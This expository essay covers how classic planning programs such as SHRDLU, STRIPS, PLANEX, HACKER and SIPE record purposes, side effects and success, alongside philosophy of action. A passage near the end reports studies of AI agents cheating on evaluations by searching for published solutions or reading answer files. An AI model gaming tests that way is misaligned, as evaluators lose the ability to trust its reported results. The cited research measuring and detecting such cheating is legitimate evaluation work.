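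He gives no argument there and only cites Winograd's 1972 account of the program described below, so any explanation of the verdict is a reconstruction. He may have been thinking that a PLANNER goal succeeds whenever a matching assertion exists, whereas achieving a purpose ordinarily involves more than finding that something is already the case. His own sketch of a mind, two chapters later, suggests another reason. There, purposes stay in a store of motives while a central process selects which to act on. If the system cannot find a plan for a purpose, it can keep the purpose and return to it when something relevant turns up. It can also construct a compromise between two conflicting purposes.

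A PLANNER goal is much shorter-lived. It becomes active when the program reaches a goal statement, and PLANNER drops it once it succeeds or fails. This makes the lucky robot hard to represent. The robot wants gold but has no plan for getting it, and a PLANNER goal without a usable procedure fails. The programmer would have to store the wish for gold as an assertion and write further procedures that use it.

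In the same chapter, though, Sloman recommends programming languages for analysing concepts because they can handle many special cases and exceptions, and he gives Winograd's work as an example. He expects such a program to miss some of the richness of a concept, but thinks we can learn from seeing what it misses.

### SHRDLU and the question "Why?"

Winograd's program SHRDLU, written partly in MICRO-PLANNER, is a good test of the verdict because it answered questions about the reasons for its actions. A user typed English sentences about toy blocks on a table, and the program moved the blocks with a simulated arm on a screen.

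Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, reprints a dialogue in which the program has moved a green pyramid out of the way after the user ordered it to stack up some blocks. When the user asks why it picked up the pyramid, the program prints "To get rid of it." The user types "why did you do that?" and the program prints "To clean off the red cube." Its next answers are that the red cube had to go on a large green cube, and that this was part of building the stack. When the user asks why it built the stack, the program prints "Because you asked me to."

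These answers have the same form as those of Anscombe's man at the pump, each giving the purpose of the step before. They come from the stack of goals. Winograd gives the example of a robot that has to grasp block B1 while it is holding block B2. The active goals are then

grasp B1 → get rid of B2 → put B2 on the table → put B2 at a certain position → move the hand.

To explain why it put B2 on the table, the program goes one step up, to the goal above, and prints that it did so to get rid of B2. If it goes up another step, it finds that it got rid of B2 to grasp B1. The program answers "how" questions by going down to the subgoals.

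However, the stack is empty by the time anyone asks, so Winograd had to save part of it. He added two functions, MEMORY and MEMOREND, to the procedures worth remembering. MEMORY runs at the start of a procedure. MEMOREND runs at the end and creates a named *event*, such as E2, with a starting time, an ending time and a reason. The reason is the name of the nearest recorded event above it in the tree of goals. If the goal came directly from the user, the reason is a special symbol meaning "because you asked me to". The program doesn't record small steps such as individual hand movements, so a chain of reasons can skip levels of the tree.

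With these functions in DIG-TUNNEL, GET-GOLD and LAY-CABLE, the robber robot would store getting the gold as its reason for digging, and the indifferent robot would store laying the cable. This difference was lost at the end of their PLANNER runs. Sloman's verdict is therefore convincing for the goal statement by itself, but too sweeping if it means that no PLANNER program could keep track of its purposes, since two small functions did much of that tracking.

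However, the record held only one reason for each event. Suppose a robot had two equally important goals, getting the gold and laying the cable, and its program took up the gold first. The program would store the gold as the reason for the tunnel. When it turned to the cable, it would find the tunnel already in the database and add nothing to the record, even though the tunnel was a means to both goals.

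SHRDLU also could not explain things it had not done on purpose. Later in the dialogue, the user asks why it dropped a block called "superblock", and the program replies that it "can't explain a non-existent event". The reply is correct, because no block had been dropped. In the simulated world, only the robot's own actions could happen, so a block could not slip. But if a real arm had dropped the block by accident, no goal-directed procedure would have run and no event would have been stored. The program would have printed the same reply, and the user could not have told whether the block had been dropped by accident or not dropped at all. A person who had dropped the block without noticing might give Anscombe's answer, "I was not aware I was doing that", but SHRDLU had no equivalent.

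SHRDLU also kept a record of which object moved, when, and where it went. The program could use this record to work out where any object had been at an earlier time, but the record did not include the reasons for the movements. An effect could therefore appear in it without any indication of whether it was intended.

The program also could not explain its methods. A "how" question about a lowest-level goal produced the reply "I can't analyze how". The procedure for getting rid of a block tried the table first, then other places, but the event record contained only the goal the move served, not the reason for choosing the table. Winograd hoped that a later system would examine its own procedures and explain, for instance, how it built stacks.

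In the 1973 account, Winograd writes that the system has "some understanding of its own motives" because it keeps parts of the goal tree. The dialogue shows only that the program could retrieve the goal behind an action and state it in English. The program stored these reasons to answer questions, whereas the index of purposes that Sloman proposed would also help a system decide what to stop or change.

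### Wanted and unwanted effects in STRIPS

STRIPS represents effects even more uniformly. If a robot's map shows the vault, its description of Dig has both the tunnel and the gold on the add list. The indifferent robot and the robber robot can use the same description, although the gold is a side effect for one and the aim of the other. Marking the gold as wanted or unwanted in this description would be a mistake, because the description covers every use of Dig, while the purpose belongs to a particular step in a particular plan.

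During its search, STRIPS chooses each operator to achieve one of its effects, but a plan that lists only the steps Dig, Return and Lay does not show which effect each step was chosen for. The STRIPS group later stored plans in triangle tables, which show the steps that supply the facts later steps need.

Checking which effects a finished plan uses doesn't reliably recover the planner's purposes, because a plan can show what an effect was useful for without showing why the planner chose the action. By this test, the tunnel looks like a means because Return and Lay both need it, and the indifferent robot's gold looks like a side effect because neither the goal nor any later step needs it. But Return also needs the robot to be at B, and it would be odd to conclude that the robot dug in order to be at B, since Return is in the plan only to undo that effect of digging. The test also fails for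 a lucky robot with a map, because the gold would look like an aim even if the program chose Dig entirely for the cable.

### Incidental phenomena

*Incidental and State-Dependent Phenomena in Robot Problem Solving* (Štěpánková and Havel, 1977) proposed a way to represent side effects separately from an action's result, so that the result would not have to list every known side effect permanently. Many side effects happen only under special conditions, and a planner that listed them all would need a separate version of the action for each set of conditions.

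In their system, an action has a condition C and a result R. It also has a procedure that generates or recognizes pairs of formulas ⟨A, B⟩, which they call the *incidental phenomena* of the action. If C and A both follow from the planner's present description of the world, then after the action the planner may put

R ∧ B

into the new description, rather than R alone. If A and B are different, the pair represents a possible side effect. If they are the same, it represents a fact that the action leaves unchanged. In this way the same device also deals with the frame problem.

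Their example is a robot that pushes boxes between three connected rooms. To push box x from room y to room z, the robot and the box must both be in y, and afterwards they are both in z. One incidental phenomenon of pushing is the pair

A: y ≠ z ∧ ∀u (IN(u, y) → u = x)
B: EMPTY(y)

In words, if the two rooms are different and x is the only box in room y, then room y is empty after the push. A planner that has to gather all the boxes in one room can ignore this pair, but one that has to empty room 2 needs it.

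An incidental phenomenon can therefore be an intended effect. The pair is the same in both problems, and the robot may push the same box through the same door, but the empty room is a by-product in one problem and the whole aim in the other. Štěpánková and Havel call incidental phenomena "catalysts for planning" and observe that the final plan does not reveal which ones the planner used. If we treat the falling gold as an incidental phenomenon of Dig, with the vault above the route as its condition, the robber robot's planner has to use the pair and the indifferent robot's planner can ignore it, though both produce the plan Dig, Return, Lay.

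A planner can also do without incidental phenomena if each combination of an action and a condition-effect pair becomes a new action. "Dig" and "dig under a vault and get gold" would then be separate actions, and a finished plan would show which one the planner had used. This requires an enormous and possibly infinite number of actions. Even then, the presence of "dig under a vault and get gold" in a plan would only show that the planner had taken the gold into account, which it may do without having the gold as a goal.

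They also mention a practical difference. Their planner assumes that the robot can check an action's condition when it is time to act, but makes no such assumption about the conditions of incidental phenomena. The robber robot can check that it is at A before it starts to dig, but it may have no way to check whether there is a vault over the route until it sees whether gold falls.

### The cost of predicting everything

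A planner that may ignore some side effects needs a way to decide which ones. The philosopher Dennett illustrates this difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* with a fable about a robot called R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 plans to rescue the battery by pulling the wagon out of the room, and does so before the bomb explodes. But the bomb is also on the wagon. R1 knows this but does not realize that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb out too.

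The cable robot's map did not show the vault, but R1 had all the facts it needed to predict that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. It expected the battery to move with the wagon, and the same reasoning applied to the bomb, but R1 failed to draw that conclusion and so moved the bomb by accident. A search that works backwards from a goal is prone to this error because it looks for ways to get the battery out, and the bomb is not part of that goal.

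In the fable, the designers respond with R1D1, a robot that works out both the intended effects and the side effects of its plans. It proves that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls. The bomb goes off while it is proving that the wheels will make more turns than there are wheels. Their next robot, R2D1, sorts implications into relevant and irrelevant ones, but it does no better because it spends its time identifying thousands that it should ignore.

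Dennett calls this general difficulty the frame problem, though he acknowledges that McCarthy and Hayes, who coined the term, meant something narrower. With the STRIPS convention for unchanged facts, R1D1 would not have to prove that the walls keep their colour, but it would still need a way to decide which of the many changes are worth working out.

PLANNER left the programmer to decide much of what a program should deduce from a new fact. Winograd thought it would be folly for a program to record everything it could deduce. It might be worth recording that somebody who likes poetry is human, but not that this person has a spleen. An antecedent procedure draws only the conclusions that a programmer considered useful. This keeps a program from getting stuck on irrelevant deductions, as R1D1 did, provided that the programmer has anticipated the relevant ones, such as those about the bomb.

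### Planning to avoid side effects

Many planners cannot represent the effects that matter. In *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues note that people usually write the descriptions for such planners by hand, for a specific task, and often leave out the symbols needed to express side effects. The cable robot's planner, for example, has no symbol for the vault and no information linking the route to gold, so it cannot predict the break-in. Klassen and colleagues expect more general descriptions, perhaps learned from data, to make side effects more visible to planners. Their own methods apply when the planner can represent an effect but its goal does not mention it, as with the indifferent robot.

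They first define side effects by comparing the beginning and end of a plan. Let I be the set of facts true at the start, G the set of facts in the goal, and δ(I, π) the set of facts true after plan π. A fact f is a side effect of π if

f ∈ δ(I, π), f ∉ I and f ∉ G,

that is, if the plan makes f true and the goal did not ask for it. If f was true at the start and is false at the end, then "not f" is also a side effect.

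By this count, the indifferent robot's plan has five side effects: there is a tunnel, the robot is at B, the robot is no longer at A, gold is in the basket, and the basket is no longer empty. The tunnel counts even though it was the robot's means of laying the cable, because the definition depends only on the goal and the two states. For a lucky robot that has gold among its goals, the gold would not count as a side effect, however the robot got it.

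A planner could then look for the plan with the fewest side effects. If the indifferent robot makes one more Return after laying the cable, it ends up back at A and the count drops from five to three, but the gold is still in the basket. In a simple count, the robot's parking place matters as much as the contents of a bank vault, and Klassen and colleagues note that the method does not single out harmful effects. A designer could weight some facts more heavily, but would have to choose the weights for each setting.

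They instead measure what a plan does to other agents. They imagine one agent carrying out its plan and another then using the same surroundings, like roommates who cook one after the other in a shared kitchen. A plan has a *goal side effect* if it leaves another agent unable to reach a goal it could have reached before. It has a *policy side effect* if it stops the other agent from reaching the goal by a particular method, even if another method would still work.

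In one example, a robot truck has to drive to a factory and leaves oil on every map cell it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily cell. The direct route cuts a beaver off from a tree and some wood, and a raccoon off from a fountain, so it has three goal side effects. The truck can also clean up to three cells. If it takes a different route and cleans some cells, only one of the three goals is out of reach. The raccoon can still get to the fountain, but not by the path it would have taken, so this plan has two policy side effects.

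To compare plans, the authors add up the blocked goals, each with a weight:

score(π) = Σ w(Ĝ, i) · [agent i can no longer reach Ĝ after π]

Here Ĝ is a possible goal of agent i, w is its weight, and the bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The weight might be the probability that agent i will act next and have that goal, or a measure of how important it is to leave the goal open. The paper translates the search for a low score into an ordinary planning problem in which actions have costs, so that an existing planner can find the best plan.

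One of the other agents could be a bank clerk who has to pay a customer in gold. If the clerk can still fetch the gold from the robot's basket at B, the indifferent robot's plan has a policy side effect, because the usual trip to the vault no longer works. If the basket is locked, the plan has a goal side effect. Including the clerk's goal in the planner's calculation would count in favor of a detour around the vault, if there was one, even without any record of what the digging was for. The robber robot's plan has the same steps and would leave the clerk in the same position, so it would get the same score.

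## When a goal comes true by luck

A *success test* is the rule by which a system, or somebody judging it, decides whether the system has achieved a goal. A PLANNER goal statement applied a very lenient one, because any matching assertion would do, wherever it came from. Three tests, each stricter than the one before, are useful for the robots:

- The *state test* requires only that the goal is true now.
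- The *purpose test* requires that the goal is true because of a step that the agent took for the sake of that goal.
- The *route test* requires, in addition, that the goal came true by roughly the route that the plan foresaw.

The table below shows how they apply to the four robots and to one variation. In the variation, the robber robot plans to drill up through the vault floor. While the drill is still a metre short, its vibration cracks the old concrete and the gold slides down into the basket.

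| Robot | Goal | State test | Purpose test | Route test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable robot | Cable from A to B | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Indifferent robot | Cable from A to B | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Robber robot | Gold in the basket | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Robber robot, cracked floor | Gold in the basket | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Lucky robot | Cable from A to B | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Lucky robot | Gold in the basket | Pass | Fail | Fail |

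The tests give the same result for the cable but different results for the gold. The lucky robot has the gold it wanted but took no step to get it. In the cracked-floor case, the robber robot dug for the gold and this brought the gold down, though not in the way it had planned. Getting gold is not a goal of the cable robot or the indifferent robot, so neither has succeeded or failed at it.

### Monitoring a plan

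Luck was a practical matter for the researchers at the Stanford Research Institute because Shakey's model of its surroundings was often wrong. Munson had argued that such a robot must monitor its plan. He described planning, execution and monitoring in one formalism and used it to analyse both the institute's current work and an imagined "ultimate" rational robot.

Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, described PLANEX, a program that monitored the execution of these plans. It had to skip any step that new information made unnecessary, repeat steps that had failed, and call STRIPS for a new plan if the old one could no longer work. Replanning after every step would have achieved much the same, but Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, judged that too inefficient.

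PLANEX relied on sets of facts called *kernels*. There is one kernel for each step of the plan and one for the goal. If all the facts in a step's kernel are true, the robot can start the plan at that step and, provided that its actions work as described, reach the goal. The calculation runs backwards. For a plan with n steps, let Sᵢ be the facts that step i needs and Aᵢ the facts that step i adds. Then

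Kₙ₊₁ = the facts that the goal needs

Kᵢ = Sᵢ together with (Kᵢ₊₁ without Aᵢ).

In words, a kernel contains what the step itself needs, plus whatever the rest of the plan needs that the step will not supply.

Many facts appear in several kernels, so a program that tested each kernel separately would prove the same facts repeatedly. Fikes and colleagues credit Munson with prompting them to try a table, which they called a *triangle table*. The one below is for the plan Dig, Return, Lay and leaves out facts the plan does not use. In it, "tunnel" means "tunnel from A to B" and "cable" means "cable from A to B".

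| Row | Needed for | True at the start | Added by Dig | Added by Return | Added by Lay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dig | robot at A | | | |
| 2 | Return | | tunnel; robot at B | | |
| 3 | Lay | drum at A | tunnel | robot at A | |
| 4 | The goal | | | | cable |

To find the kernel for a step, we take that step's row and every row below it, but ignore the columns for that step and later steps. For Return, this means rows 2 to 4 and only the columns "True at the start" and "Added by Dig", which contain the drum, the tunnel and the robot's position at B. The plan has four kernels.

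| Kernel | Facts that must be true | What PLANEX does |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | cable | Stops |
| 3 | robot at A; drum at A; tunnel | Runs Lay |
| 2 | robot at B; drum at A; tunnel | Runs Return |
| 1 | robot at A; drum at A | Runs Dig |

Before each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the highest number down and acts on the first one that is true. If nothing unexpected happens, it runs Dig, Return and Lay in order and then stops. But suppose the robot, still at A, detects an old service tunnel that leads to B. Kernels 1 and 3 are now both true. PLANEX finds kernel 3 first, so it skips Dig and Return and runs Lay. If somebody has already laid the cable, kernel 4 is true and the robot does nothing.

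The same procedure deals with bad luck. If the drill fails to bite and the robot is still at A, kernel 1 is the highest true kernel, so PLANEX runs Dig again. If somebody has taken the drum away, no kernel is true, so STRIPS has to make a new plan. In *Research and Applications Artificial Intelligence*, Raphael, Duda and colleagues describe the underlying rule of thumb as running the "legal" operator closest to the goal, and note that PLANEX may skip ahead because "a stroke of luck" has made some operators unnecessary.

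In a longer example from Fikes, the robot has to push three boxes together. Its six-step plan is to go to box 1, push it to box 2, go to the next room, go to box 3, push box 3 through the door, and push it to box 2. The robot's model is wrong in three ways: it doesn't show that box 1 is already next to box 2, it leaves out a box that is in the way, and it doesn't show that the door is shut.

The robot bumps into the unlisted box, photographs it and adds it to the model. On its next attempt it reaches the place where box 1 should be, touches nothing, takes another picture and corrects the position of box 1. PLANEX can now prove that box 1 is next to box 2, so it skips the push and sends the robot towards the next room. When the robot finds the door shut, no kernel is true any longer. STRIPS plans a detour through a third room, which brings the robot and box 3 to a place where the last step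 of the original plan can complete the task. PLANEX then returns "success", although no step of the plan put box 1 next to box 2.

PLANEX could also change which objects a plan used, because the stored plan had variables in place of particular boxes and doors. In an imaginary example from Fikes and colleagues, a robot has to push a box to a window and climb on it to close the window. It finds a different box already there, and PLANEX uses that one instead. STRIPS also occasionally made the mistake of producing a plan in which one step exactly undid another. PLANEX checked from the goal backwards and left out both steps, since the situation was the same before and after them.

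A full triangle table also includes effects that the plan does not use, and marks the effects that it does use. The marks were meant to show which effects of a step are important, "as opposed to side effects", and why the plan needs them. "Gold in the basket" would appear unmarked in the column for Dig in the indifferent robot's table, but would have a mark in the row for the goal in the robber robot's table.

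The table therefore holds some of the information that the purpose test requires, but PLANEX checked only whether a fact was true, not whether the step at the head of the column had made it true. In the cable example, "tunnel" is listed under Dig, but the old service tunnel also satisfies the entry. The design lasted for years at the institute, and Nilsson (1985), in *Triangle Tables*, returned to it as a possible basis for a general programming language for robots.

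### Deciding when to stop

PLANEX used the state test to decide when to stop, which is the right test for that decision. Once the goal is true, further work towards it is wasted and may do damage. An executor that used the purpose test would dig a tunnel for a new cable even if a working one already connected A and B. The state test also requires no history, so a robot that has just been switched on can apply it without knowing who laid the cable.

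A test of whether the goal is true is only as good as the description of the goal and the robot's information. A broken cable may satisfy "cable from A to B" as well as a working one, and a false sensor reading can make the robot stop too early. Describing the goal more fully or checking the sensor can help with these problems, but requiring the robot to do the work itself would solve neither.

Sometimes, though, the owner does care who did the work. For example, the owner may have set the task to find out whether the robot could dig. The robot should still stop once the cable is in place, but because of the old service tunnel, the owner has learned nothing about its digging.

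### What a lucky run shows

A success that the plan did little to cause is poor evidence that the plan will work again. After the run with the three boxes, a system that kept one success count for the whole plan would credit all six steps, including a push that never happened. Keeping a separate count for each step would avoid this error.

STRIPS generalized a plan from the proof that the plan should work, and could store it before the robot had moved. A lucky run therefore could not make a bad plan look good, though a mistake in the description of an action could.

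A system that learns from results is more easily misled by luck. Suppose the lucky robot's program strengthens whatever it did before a success, and uses the state test to decide what counts as a success. It will then favor digging as a way to get gold, and at the next site it will dig and find only clay. The useful lesson from the accident was that this particular route runs under a vault. To learn this, the program would have to record that the gold came from a step it had taken for another purpose.

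Crediting a robot with skill raises the same difficulty, because skill is the ability to produce a result reliably. Suppose a warehouse robot's owner tells it 100 times to get box 7 into the loading bay. In 60 of the runs, a worker moves the box there before the robot reaches it. The executor detects that the goal is already true and stops, as it should. In the other 40 runs, the robot carries out its plan, and the box ends up in the bay 20 times. In 4 of those 20 runs, the robot drops the box and it happens to slide into the bay.

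| Success test | Runs counted | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| State test | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Purpose test | 40 | 20 | 50% |
| Route test | 40 | 16 | 40% |

The purpose and route tests leave out the 60 runs in which the robot never tried its plan because the worker got there first. If the owner moves the robot to a warehouse without workers, the box will probably reach the bay in about half the runs. If the floor there is also so rough that dropped boxes stay where they land, the best estimate is 40%, half the state test's figure.

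We can write the effect of the workers' help as a formula. Let q be the probability that somebody else achieves the goal first, and p the probability that the goal comes true when the robot does try its plan. The success rate under the state test is then

M = q + (1 − q)p,

which in this case is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Solving for p gives

p = (M − q) / (1 − q).

If nobody recorded who moved the box, the owner can estimate q by switching the robot off for some runs and counting how often the box reaches the bay anyway. This works only if the workers' help doesn't depend on how hard the job is. If they tend to move the box on days when it is easy to reach, the robot's 40 attempts were harder than average, and 50% understates its ability.

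Luck can also make the worse of two robots look better. Suppose a second robot works in a quiet warehouse, where somebody else moves the box in only 10 of 100 runs. It tries its plan in the other 90 and succeeds in 63 of them, or 70%. Under the state test it scores 73%, while the robot in the busy warehouse scores 80% even though its plan works only half the time.

Current tests of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, have the same weakness if they grade only the end state, such as whether the agent submitted the right answer. The main worry there is cheating, which *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, defines as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is outside the task or against its rules. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on 23 hacking exercises. On average, the models passed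 41.5% of the exercises, but only 26.1% without cheating. Some had searched the internet for published solutions or read the file that contained the answer. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Cheating differs from passing by accident, because an agent that opens the answer file in order to pass does so deliberately and may pass exactly as it planned. But it departs from the route the testers intended, so they have to examine how it got the answer. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, makes this easier by planting loopholes in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

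### Deviant causal chains

The purpose test depends on the word "because", and Davidson found a problem with it. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he imagines a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His wish and belief caused the movement that fulfilled the wish, but he did not let go intentionally. This is a *deviant causal chain*. Davidson's account of intention excludes it only by requiring causation "in the right way", and he despaired of saying exactly what the right way is.

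A causal chain can also depart from the agent's plan after the agent has acted. In an example that Davidson credits to Daniel Bennett, a man tries to kill somebody by shooting him. The shot misses but stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man did fire intentionally and got the result he wanted, but not in the way he expected. The robber robot under the cracked floor is in a similar position.

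In a robot version of the climber example, a machine is holding a crate in an electric gripper when its program receives the goal "crate on the ground". The planner predicts that opening the gripper would achieve this. But the computation draws so much current that the gripper loses power and drops the crate before the program sends a command to open the gripper. The goal and the prediction both helped cause the drop, and the goal is now true.

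The dropped crate passes the state test. It fails the purpose test, as long as a "step" has to be an action that the program started, and an engineer could confirm this by checking that the log contains no command to drop the crate. The cracked floor is harder to exclude because the robber robot did start digging to get the gold, so a route test is needed as well.

One proposed repair is to require, as the route test does, that events match the agent's plan. This excludes the gunman's case, because his plan did not include pigs. But no plan covers every detail, so the match can only be rough, and it is hard to say how rough. The robber robot still succeeds as planned if the gold lands a little to the left of where it expected, but it succeeds by luck if a guard hears the drill, panics and throws the gold down the hole. The cracked-floor case is somewhere between these two.

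The answer also depends on how much detail the plan contains. A STRIPS plan specifies only that the robot will dig and that the gold will then be in the basket. The case of the cracked floor matches that plan, and would fail to match only if the plan included drilling through the floor. But a very strict test would mistake competence for luck. PLANEX departed from its plan whenever it skipped a step or used a different box, and we would normally count that as competence.

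Another suggestion is that the reason must cause the movement directly, without an intermediate cause such as an attack of nerves. But every action has intermediate causes. Shakey's computer, for example, was not on board, so it sent commands to the vehicle by radio. A radio link is an acceptable part of the causal chain and a power failure is not, even though the radio link is no more direct.

Control may explain the difference better. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt held in "The Problem of Action" (1978) that a movement is an action if the agent is guiding it. A driver coasting downhill may be guiding the car without touching anything, because he is ready to intervene. Christopher Peacocke, in *Holistic Explanation* (1979), required that what the agent does depend in detail on what the agent intends. The dropped crate fails this requirement, because the power failure would have dropped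 it in the same way and place even if the program had planned to lower it gently or put it down a metre further left.

Peacocke also described a difficult case for this view. A neurophysiologist reads a man's intentions and stimulates his nerves so that his body moves exactly as he intends. The movements depend on his intentions in every detail, yet it is doubtful that they are his own actions. A similar doubt would arise if a technician read a robot's plan on a screen and worked its gripper by remote control. Requiring control over the movement also does not rule out the case of the pigs, since the gunman may have had perfect control of his finger. Requiring control all the way to the result would be too strict, because a robot that throws a ball has no control over it after letting go but may still hit the target through skill.

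Engineers can manage without a general solution by deciding in advance how closely a run has to match the plan. They may reasonably count the early fall as a success if they are choosing a robot for more vaults with cracked floors, but they should not if they want to know whether the drill can get through sound concrete.

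## Storing the reason for each action

Applying the purpose test requires knowing which goal each step was serving when the robot took it. A *purpose record* links an action or a plan step to the goal it serves. SHRDLU kept a simple one but used it only to answer questions about the past. Other designers wanted programs to use such records while planning and acting, to protect results that later steps needed and to stop work that no longer served a purpose.

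### HACKER's comments

HACKER, a program that Gerald Sussman wrote at MIT in the early 1970s, could read comments as data. Programmers write comments to explain what each part of a program is for, and computers normally skip them. *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* (Sussman, 1973) describes HACKER as a problem solver that improves with practice. It keeps a library of procedures, indexed by the kinds of problem they solve. If none applies, it writes a new one from general knowledge about the subject and programming, and it may add a generalized version to the library.

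HACKER works with toy blocks on a table and a hand that can lift one block at a time, provided nothing is on top of that block. In *Progress Report*, Sussman (1973) starts HACKER with a single procedure for putting block X on block Y. The procedure contains one command, PUTON X Y, and a comment that this command *needs* X to have a clear top and Y to have space for X.

Suppose that block C is on block A and a user asks for A to be on B. PUTON fails and returns an error message. HACKER goes back through the procedure, tests the comment and finds that A's top is not clear. It then writes code to meet both needs, and the procedure becomes, in simplified form:

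```
to put X on Y:
    SETUP for the move:
        achieve "X has a clear top", then protect it
        achieve "Y has space for X", then protect it
        lift both protections
    PUTON X Y
```

SETUP is another comment, which marks the indented lines as preparation for the move. HACKER does not yet have a procedure for clearing a block's top, so it builds one in stages, with a comment at each stage, and ends up putting C on the table. We can answer Anscombe's "Why?" by following the comments outwards from that action. HACKER puts C on the table so that it is not on A, which leaves nothing on A, which gives A a clear top, which lets the hand put A on B.

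The "protect" lines determine how long a result has to last. Minsky and Papert (1973), in *Proposal to ARPA for Continued Research on A.I. for 1973*, illustrate why this matters with a bug. A program has to put a blue block on a green block that has a pyramid on it. To make space, the program moves the pyramid onto the blue block. This clears the green block, but the blue block also needs a clear top, and the hand cannot lift it with the pyramid there.

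With protection, the run goes as follows:

1. The blue block already has a clear top, so the program only has to protect this fact.
2. The green block has no space, so the program has to move the pyramid.
3. Putting the pyramid on the blue block would make a protected fact false, so the program may not do it.
4. The pyramid goes on the table instead. The program protects the space on the green block, then lifts both protections.
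5. PUTON moves the blue block onto the green one.

A rule about blocks, such as never putting anything on a block you are about to move, would also have fixed this bug. Minsky and Papert prefer Sussman's solution because it is about goals and subgoals, so it applies beyond blocks. For example, it would prevent a robot from filling in its tunnel before laying the cable.

Sussman also wanted HACKER to learn from plans that had worked. In one example, it has to put both A and B on block C. It puts A in the middle of C, the most stable place, and then finds no room for B. It cannot take A off, because "A is on C" is a protected result, so it pushes A into a corner and puts B in the space. The task is complete, but HACKER has moved A twice in a row, which it treats as a sign that the first move was wrong. A history list shows which procedure call made each move and for what goal. HACKER uses it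 to find the instruction that put A in the middle and changes that instruction so that A goes straight to the corner. Sussman had not yet coded this kind of debugging when he described it.

### Causal links

HACKER's comments belong to programs. *Understanding Lisp Programs Towards A Programmers Apprentice* (1974), which also dealt with annotating programs, has a section on "purpose links". Planning researchers developed a similar device for plans, the *causal link*, which records that one step supplies a condition that another step needs. If Dig supplies the tunnel for Lay, we can write

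Dig —tunnel→ Lay.

David McAllester and David Rosenblitt's "Systematic Nonlinear Planning" (1991) describes a planner that relies on such links. It treats the starting facts as effects of a dummy step, Start, and the goals as needs of another dummy step, Finish. It then repeatedly picks a condition that has no supplier and finds one, either by adding a step or by using a step that is already in the plan. Each time, it stores a link. For the cable robot, it might create these links in this order:

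| Link | Where the supplier came from |
|---|---|
| Lay —cable→ Finish | The planner adds Lay |
| Start —drum at A→ Lay | Starting facts |
| Dig —tunnel→ Lay | The planner adds Dig |
| Start —robot at A→ Dig | Starting facts |
| Return —robot at A→ Lay | The planner adds Return |
| Dig —tunnel→ Return | Dig is already in the plan |
| Dig —robot at B→ Return | Dig is already in the plan |

A triangle table contains much the same information, but here the planner records each link as it makes the choice and protects the link for the rest of the search. A step r *threatens* the link s —p→ t if r deletes p and could come between s and t. The planner then has to place r before s or after t, or find another supplier for p.

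The links also let a program read off which effects of a step the plan relies on. For a step s, these are

W(s) = all conditions p such that the plan contains a link s —p→ t, for some step t.

Any effect on a step's add list that is not in W(step) is a by-product. If the map shows the vault, Dig adds the tunnel, the robot's position at B and the gold. In the indifferent robot's plan, W(Dig) contains only the tunnel and the position, so the gold is a by-product. The robber robot's plan also has the link Dig —gold→ Finish, so its W(Dig) includes the gold.

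This difference can affect what the robots do. Suppose each robot also has to empty its basket during the job. The indifferent robot's planner can schedule this at any time. For the robber robot, emptying the basket after Dig would threaten the link that carries the gold, so its planner has to schedule it before Dig.

A plan can rely on an effect that was not the reason for adding the step. As the table's second column shows, the planner added Dig for the tunnel and only later used it to bring the robot to B for Return. A planner that stores where each supplier came from can tell which effect it added a step to achieve and which effects it used later.

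But as with SHRDLU's single stored reason, this distinction can be arbitrary if the planner has two equally important goals and happens to take up one first. The full set of links could be the same in either order, so it would be a mistake to treat the first link as the robot's only purpose.

### SIPE's plan rationale

A robot can also use such links when something unexpected happens. *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) describes SIPE, a planner from SRI that stores what Wilkins calls the *plan rationale*. Each goal in a SIPE plan has a slot called MAINSTEP, which points to a later step that depends on the goal. The goal must stay true until the robot has carried out that step. If the goal is the main purpose of the plan rather than preparation for something else, the slot contains the word PURPOSE.

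A goal that is already true also gets an entry, called a *phantom*, so that the system can check that it stays true. For the cable robot, the main entries would be:

| Condition | How the plan gets it | MAINSTEP |
|---|---|---|
| Drum at A | Already true (phantom) | Lay |
| Tunnel from A to B | Dig | Lay |
| Robot at A | Return | Lay |
| Cable from A to B | Lay | PURPOSE |

When somebody reports an unexpected fact, SIPE assumes that the last action had its expected effects and inserts an imaginary "Mother Nature" action after it to account for the unexpected fact. It then checks the rest of the plan against the rationale. If somebody reports that the drum is no longer at A after Dig, a phantom has become false before its MAINSTEP, so SIPE adds the goal of getting the drum back. If the drum disappears after Lay, SIPE does not react, because no remaining step requires it.

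SIPE treats a *precondition* differently, as a sign of whether a method is suitable. Suppose it chose a digging method that works only in clay, and someone reports rock ahead. SIPE goes back up to the goal of having a tunnel and looks for another method, rather than trying to turn the rock into clay. The rationale shows how much of the plan depended on the clay, so SIPE can keep the rest.

SIPE also checks whether unexpected events have helped. If the main effect of a later action is already true, SIPE marks a place where the plan might be shortened. PLANEX could skip steps too, but SIPE also records what happened. The gold in the cable robot's basket would appear in the plan as an effect of Mother Nature, so a reader would not think the plan had called for gold.

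This label can also mislead, because the digging made the gold fall. A Mother Nature entry shows that an effect was unexpected, but not whether the robot's own action caused it. SIPE depended on its user to type in unexpected facts, and it treated them as correct. Wilkins considered translating camera images and other sensor readings into such facts a crucial problem for controlling a robot, and left it for later work.

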